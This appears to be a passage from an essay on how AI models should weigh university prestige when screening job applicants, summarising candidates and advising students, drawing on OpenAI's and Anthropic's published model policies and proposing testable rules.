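When a student asks which universities to consider, the model should first find out about their grades, subject, budget and where they are willing to live. It can then suggest both ambitious and safer choices, and explain each. It could also mention options the student may not have heard of, such as direct admission, in which colleges offer places to students before they apply. Common App (2026), which runs a shared application system, has 234 institutions in its direct admission programme for 2026–27.

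### Does honest advice make the bias worse?

One objection is that telling people about biased employers strengthens the bias. If ambitious students hear that banks prefer MIT, more of them will compete to go there. MIT's graduates may then become stronger as a group, which gives the banks a better reason to prefer them. Good students at other universities may stop applying to banks, so the banks never learn how good those students are. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could have this effect on a far larger scale than any careers adviser.

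This has some merit, because places at MIT are limited and advice can't get everyone in. It may only make applicants put more effort and money into competing, as a higher cutoff did in Spence's example.

But if the chatbot kept quiet, the banks would still prefer MIT, and many students would find out anyway. Ella's parents or school counsellor would probably tell her. Femi may have nobody to ask except the chatbot, so silence would hurt her most. If honest advice reaches students like her, some of them may compete for places that would otherwise go to people with better-informed parents.

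The objection is stronger when the advice goes beyond the facts. "Banks prefer MIT graduates" may be true and useful, but if Femi follows the advice "so don't bother applying," she loses a chance at a job and the bank doesn't see her work. The model could tell her which employers set work tests and suggest that she apply anyway. If a bank's recruiter asks the same model where to look for analysts, the model can tell him that his preference for MIT may be stronger than the evidence supports. That might reduce the bias without withholding information from Femi.

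## What a defensible model policy would say

The chatbot that tells Femi how banks recruit and the software that ranks Anna above Beth may run on the same model. Its developer has to decide how the model should treat a university's name in each role, and what it should do when an employer wants the name treated differently.

### What developers publish

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models to uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". It also told them not to show a preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context required it. In OpenAI's example, a model that gives 5 out of 5 to a proof of Pythagoras's theorem by a student called Mike must also give 5 to the same proof by Maria.

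This fairness rule doesn't mention universities, so a model has to judge whether "MIT" is relevant. Two examples about advertising for a roommate are a little closer to this question. If a user wants the advertisement to exclude white people, the model should leave out that condition, but if the user wants to exclude parents, the model should write the advertisement as requested. A preference for MIT graduates is more like the second request, since neither is based on race. But choosing whom to live with is a private matter, and employers usually have to meet a higher standard.

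OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work. Businesses that build products on the model direct it within limits that OpenAI sets. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the order of priority among instructions fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Comparing CVs from famous and obscure universities is often such a situation.

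OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in employment, education or credit without human review. They also prohibit using the models to profile people or infer sensitive attributes. They do not mention school prestige.

Suppose a model ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The recruiter has reviewed the choice among those 20, but nobody has reviewed the 480 rejections, and a scoring bonus for attending MIT may have decided some of them. The policies cover any step that materially affects a person's consequential interests, so they arguably require human review of the rejections too.

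OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer solely responsible for how it uses the model's output and for judging whether that output suits the purpose. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* prohibits discrimination, but only on the basis of protected attributes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Beth can read the Model Spec, but she can't see what the employer told the model or why it gave her 7.5.

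In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic told Claude to treat a business customer much like a fairly trusted employer, and to follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Claude should refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against the *users* of its product. But Beth isn't a user when a recruiter uploads her CV, so she depends on a more general instruction to consider other people's interests.

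Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists résumé screening as a high-risk use, which requires review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI is involved. But these requirements apply only to consumer-facing products, so they may not cover a tool that only recruiters see. Neither of Anthropic's documents has a rule on school prestige.

### Four policies compared

A developer could train its models to ignore prestige, to weigh it as human recruiters do, to count it only for what it adds to the other evidence, or to follow whatever the employer instructs. The table shows Anna's lead over Beth under the first three policies when their test scores are equal. MIT graduates average 0.5 higher, as before, but the recruiters believe the difference is 1.

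| Evidence besides the university | Ignore prestige | Copy these recruiters | Count only what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rough test | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Good test | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Ignoring prestige is the easiest policy to check. An auditor can change the university on an application and see whether the result changes by more than noise, without knowing how good either university's graduates are. Ignoring prestige also reduces accuracy only slightly. If half the applicants come from each university, ignoring the name raises the average squared error by about 6% when the employer knows nothing else, 3% after the rough test and 1% after the good one.

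A model may need to know where an applicant studied to interpret other evidence, such as an A graded on a curve. A policy that ignores prestige could still let the model look up what the course covered and how strictly the university grades, while giving the name itself no credit. This works for Framingham State, but it may not work for a small foreign college that publishes neither.

The best case for copying human recruiters is that they may know things about a job that no CV or test records. An employer that buys software to save time also hasn't asked the developer to change its hiring standards. But recruiters disagree about prestige. Those Rivera interviewed cared a great deal about it, while those who received Mihut's applications hardly seemed to care, so the developer would have to choose whom to copy. Averaging many recruiters would cancel their individual quirks but keep any mistake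 they share. In the table, copying the recruiters is exactly as inaccurate as ignoring prestige, and it would be harder to justify to Beth.

The most accurate policy is to count prestige only as far as it adds to the other evidence, if the developer knows how much it adds. Usually nobody knows, because there aren't results from enough applicants. A wrong estimate matters less when the other evidence is good. After the good test, the university's name counts for only a fifth of the difference between the universities. If the developer thought that difference was 0.5 and it was really 0.8, the model would put Anna 0.10 ahead instead of 0.16.

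A developer who gets the numbers right could still be using prestige as a proxy, as in the example of group A. If nobody has recorded applicants' group membership, the developer can't rule this out, and the argument for ignoring prestige is stronger.

Following the employer's instructions also has some advantages. He knows the job and is the most likely to end up in court. If employers chose different weights, Beth would face various standards instead of one set by a software company. But applicants have no say in the instructions and rarely learn what they were. A model that follows instructions could apply an unlawful list to thousands of people before anyone complained, and the courts would help only applicants who could get the evidence to sue.

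A reasonable compromise would be to count prestige only as far as it adds to the other evidence. Employers could reduce its weight, even to zero, without giving a reason, but they would need evidence to increase it. Anna could object that ignoring prestige takes away an advantage she has earned, but that advantage is small, 0.10 after a good test, whereas a school list would rule Beth out of the job.

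### Does scale call for a stricter standard?

A model used by many employers can repeat the same mistake against the same people. This is one reason to require evidence before a model favours an MIT graduate, even though it may seem unfair when human recruiters are rarely asked for any.

Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting Beth. If they decide independently, she can expect three wrongful rejections on average, and the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If they all use one model that gives each of them the same answer about her, the average is still three, but there is a 30% chance that all ten wrongly reject her and a 70% chance that none do.

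In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason doesn't necessarily wrong that person. But an algorithm that applies the same arbitrary reason across a whole sector can shut someone out of a large share of opportunities. They think this is a moral problem even if the algorithm passes the standard tests of fairness between groups. As one remedy, they discuss adding some randomness so that the same people don't lose every time.

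Employers can suffer from shared software too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyse two firms that take turns hiring from the same candidates. An algorithm may rank candidates more accurately than either firm's own staff, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if neither had used it. This can happen because the firm that picks second takes the next name on the same list, whereas its own staff might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

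Using one model for millions of decisions makes the most difference where recruiters would have disagreed. If ten thousand recruiters all overrated MIT to the same degree, replacing them with a model that did the same would leave Beth no worse off. But roughly a third of the recruiters in Rivera's study did not use prestige. If that were true of recruiters generally, someone applying to ten employers would have about a 98% chance of meeting at least one who ignored it. She would have no chance of that if all ten employers used the same model and it always counted prestige.

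The argument is also weaker when the model gives an MIT degree exactly the weight it warrants, because the employers are then sharing an accurate estimate. Creel and Hellman's concern remains, since an unusually good Framingham State graduate would still lose out with all of them, but any employer with the same evidence and correct averages would have ranked her the same way. Employers who give the model different instructions or collect different evidence may also reach different decisions, so repeated rejection may be less common than among the single vendor's clients that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

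The scale at which a model is used justifies stricter testing. Nobody can test a recruiter on ten thousand pairs of CVs to measure how much she favours MIT, but a developer can test a model this way and spread the cost over all its customers. Scale is a weaker argument for giving prestige no weight at all, because a model that gives it slightly too much weight may still treat Beth better than most of the people it replaces.

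### A proposed set of rules

The rules below are a proposal, not a summary of any developer's policy. Each includes a test that an outsider could run and depends on disputable premises.

| Rule | A model breaks it if | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer direct evidence of ability, such as a work sample | It ranks someone from a famous university above someone with a clearly better sample | The sample resembles the job, and the applicant did the work |
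| Give prestige little or no weight when such evidence exists | Swapping a famous university for an ordinary one changes scores noticeably more than swapping two ordinary ones | The evidence covers most of what the name would show |
| Never infer a protected trait from a school | It guesses an applicant's race from "Howard", or scores her differently because of that guess | Treating people by a guess about their race is wrong even if it improves predictions |
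| State when prestige affected a result | Removing the name changes the ranking, but the output doesn't mention this | Someone will read the statement and can act on it |
| Ask for validation before applying a school list | It rejects everyone from unlisted universities without asking why the list is relevant | A list can exclude many good applicants, and employers can get evidence about it |
| Describe the effects of prestige truthfully in advice | It hides or exaggerates known effects, or tells poorer students less | Describing a preference doesn't endorse it, and students are better off knowing |

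Work samples are less reliable evidence of ability than they were a few years ago, because the results of a data-analysis task completed at home may mostly show which AI model the applicant used. That may be fine if the job allows the same tools, but otherwise the employer needs a short supervised task. An employer could also use a scoring form with no entry for the university, as in Basu and Chakraborty's remedy, as long as scorers don't reward prestige under entries such as "fit".

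The ban on inferring protected traits would apply even if race predicted performance in some firm's data. An auditor could test compliance with several pairs of universities. The ban shouldn't stop employers from separately collecting data on race, with applicants' consent, to audit the model.

The software should score each application with and without the university and report both numbers, because a model's own explanation isn't a reliable way to tell whether prestige affected the result, as Karvonen and Marks's tests with names suggest. Anna's application, for example, might score 7.8 with "MIT" and 7.5 without it. Scoring twice doubles the cost of screening, but that cost is small. Scores also vary from run to run, so it may take several repeats to get a reliable difference.

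Asking an employer to validate his list is a request for evidence, so it doesn't conflict with the 2025 Model Spec, in which OpenAI told models never to ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A recruiter's intentions wouldn't show whether the list is valid, since he can have innocent reasons for using one that predicts nothing. The model can rank all the applicants while it waits for the evidence.

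Good evidence would compare how graduates of listed and unlisted universities had performed in similar jobs, keeping supervisors' opinions of the universities out of it as far as possible. Higher pay among graduates of listed universities wouldn't be enough. An employer could lie about having evidence, and the model would probably not find out, but the lie would be in writing and a court might later read it.

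### Five requests

If a recruiter asks a model to rank 40 analysts who have all completed a supervised task, the model should rank them by their task results and relevant experience, and ignore where they went to university. Even if the model gave MIT its full warranted weight, Beth would need to score only 0.125 higher than Anna to draw level, by the earlier arithmetic. If two applicants' results are too close to separate, the model should call it a tie and suggest interviewing both. It should not use MIT to break the tie, because prestige would then decide who gets the interview.

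A harder request is to rank 300 applicants from only their names, degrees and universities. The model can't give prestige "little weight" here, because when nothing else separates the applicants, a bonus of 0.01 puts every MIT graduate above every Framingham State graduate, just as a bonus of 3 would. Yet if the two groups' averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations, a randomly chosen MIT graduate would be better than a randomly chosen Framingham State graduate only about 64% of the time.

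The model should therefore say that it can't rank these people well, and offer to write a short task for them. If the employer can't wait, he could pick interviewees by lottery from everyone with a suitable degree. The model should tell him that the lottery is fairer but less accurate. If half the applicants came from each university, the people he interviewed would average 0.25 in ability, compared with 0.5 if he interviewed only MIT graduates. If he prefers to sort by university, the model should at least label the result as a ranking of universities, not of applicants.

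Next, suppose an employer tells the model to consider only graduates of twenty top universities. The model should ask what the list is for. A firm that can afford to visit only twenty campuses may use a list to decide where to hold recruitment events, which is much less worrying if anyone can still apply. If the list is for rejecting people, the model should ask for validation, mention any legal risk, and point out that the employer may lose strong applicants. In the earlier example, 52 of the 300 applicants came from listed universities. Even if they averaged 0.5 higher in ability than the rest, there would be about a 54% chance that the most able applicant came from an unlisted university.

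If the employer has no evidence but insists, the model could rank everyone and put the university in a separate column so he can filter the ranking himself. He would then see that Beth had the third-best work sample before deciding whether to delete her. Critics might still say that this lets the developer avoid blame while Beth gets rejected anyway. Where the law forbids filtering by university, the model should refuse to do it or help him do it.

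Suppose a graduate-admissions committee asks a model for one-page summaries of 200 applications for a PhD in economics. The model's wording can influence which applicants the professors choose. It should report the content of each applicant's courses, what research she did and what research jobs her university offered. "Took both advanced maths courses available" is more useful than "limited maths background" or "from a less selective institution". The model can still include the university's name, because professors may need it to interpret a transcript, and South Korea's experience with masking high school names suggests that hiding it can hurt applicants from poorly resourced places. The committee could swap the university names in some applications and check whether the adjectives change.

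Finally, suppose Beth is 18 again and asks a chatbot to help her choose between MIT and Framingham State. The chatbot isn't comparing her with other applicants, so it has no reason to ignore prestige. It should tell her what is known about costs, degrees and careers, including that several AI models have scored MIT applicants slightly higher in experiments. OpenAI's 2025 rules support this. They listed concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering a user, and instructed models to discuss group differences openly, with SAT scores by parents' education as an example.

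It is less clear whether the chatbot should also recommend one of the universities. In the 2025 Model Spec, a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend gets help thinking it through but no verdict. A choice of university has more measurable consequences, and a student with no one else to ask may need more than a list of considerations. A conditional recommendation therefore seems reasonable, such as "MIT, if the grant covers most of the difference and you want to work in consulting".

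### Where people would still disagree

Some people will reject the compromise because it lets employers use prestige at all. Someone who shares Hellman's view of compounding injustice might want the model to favour Beth when the candidates are close and her circumstances were unjust. The model would then need information about why she went to Framingham State. Asking every applicant to describe past injustices would be intrusive and would reward whoever told the best story. Others will think the compromise places too great a burden on employers who have done nothing unlawful.

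A validation requirement is hardest on small firms. A company that hires two analysts a year will never have enough results to show that its list works, so the rule effectively bans it from using one. A policy could let small firms rely on studies of similar jobs elsewhere, but then one weak study could justify thousands of lists.

These rules also raise the question of who should make them. If a few developers decide how much prestige counts for employers in Boston, Lagos and Seoul, they have a great deal of power over hiring that no legislature gave them. OpenAI itself warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against models that substitute their own judgment for people's. But a developer can't avoid the problem by setting no rule, because the model will still give prestige some weight, which it learned in training.

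The consultancy whose clients like to see "MIT" on its website is perhaps the hardest case. Preferring MIT graduates may be good for business, and the firm could prove it with sales figures. Some people see this as no different from hiring someone who speaks the clients' language, while others see it as closer to a restaurant owner giving in to customers' prejudice. Universities, though, don't have the history that makes racial exclusion so serious. A model could respect the firm's choice without endorsing the clients' belief by recording the preference as "clients value this name" and keeping it out of its estimate of how well Anna would do the work.
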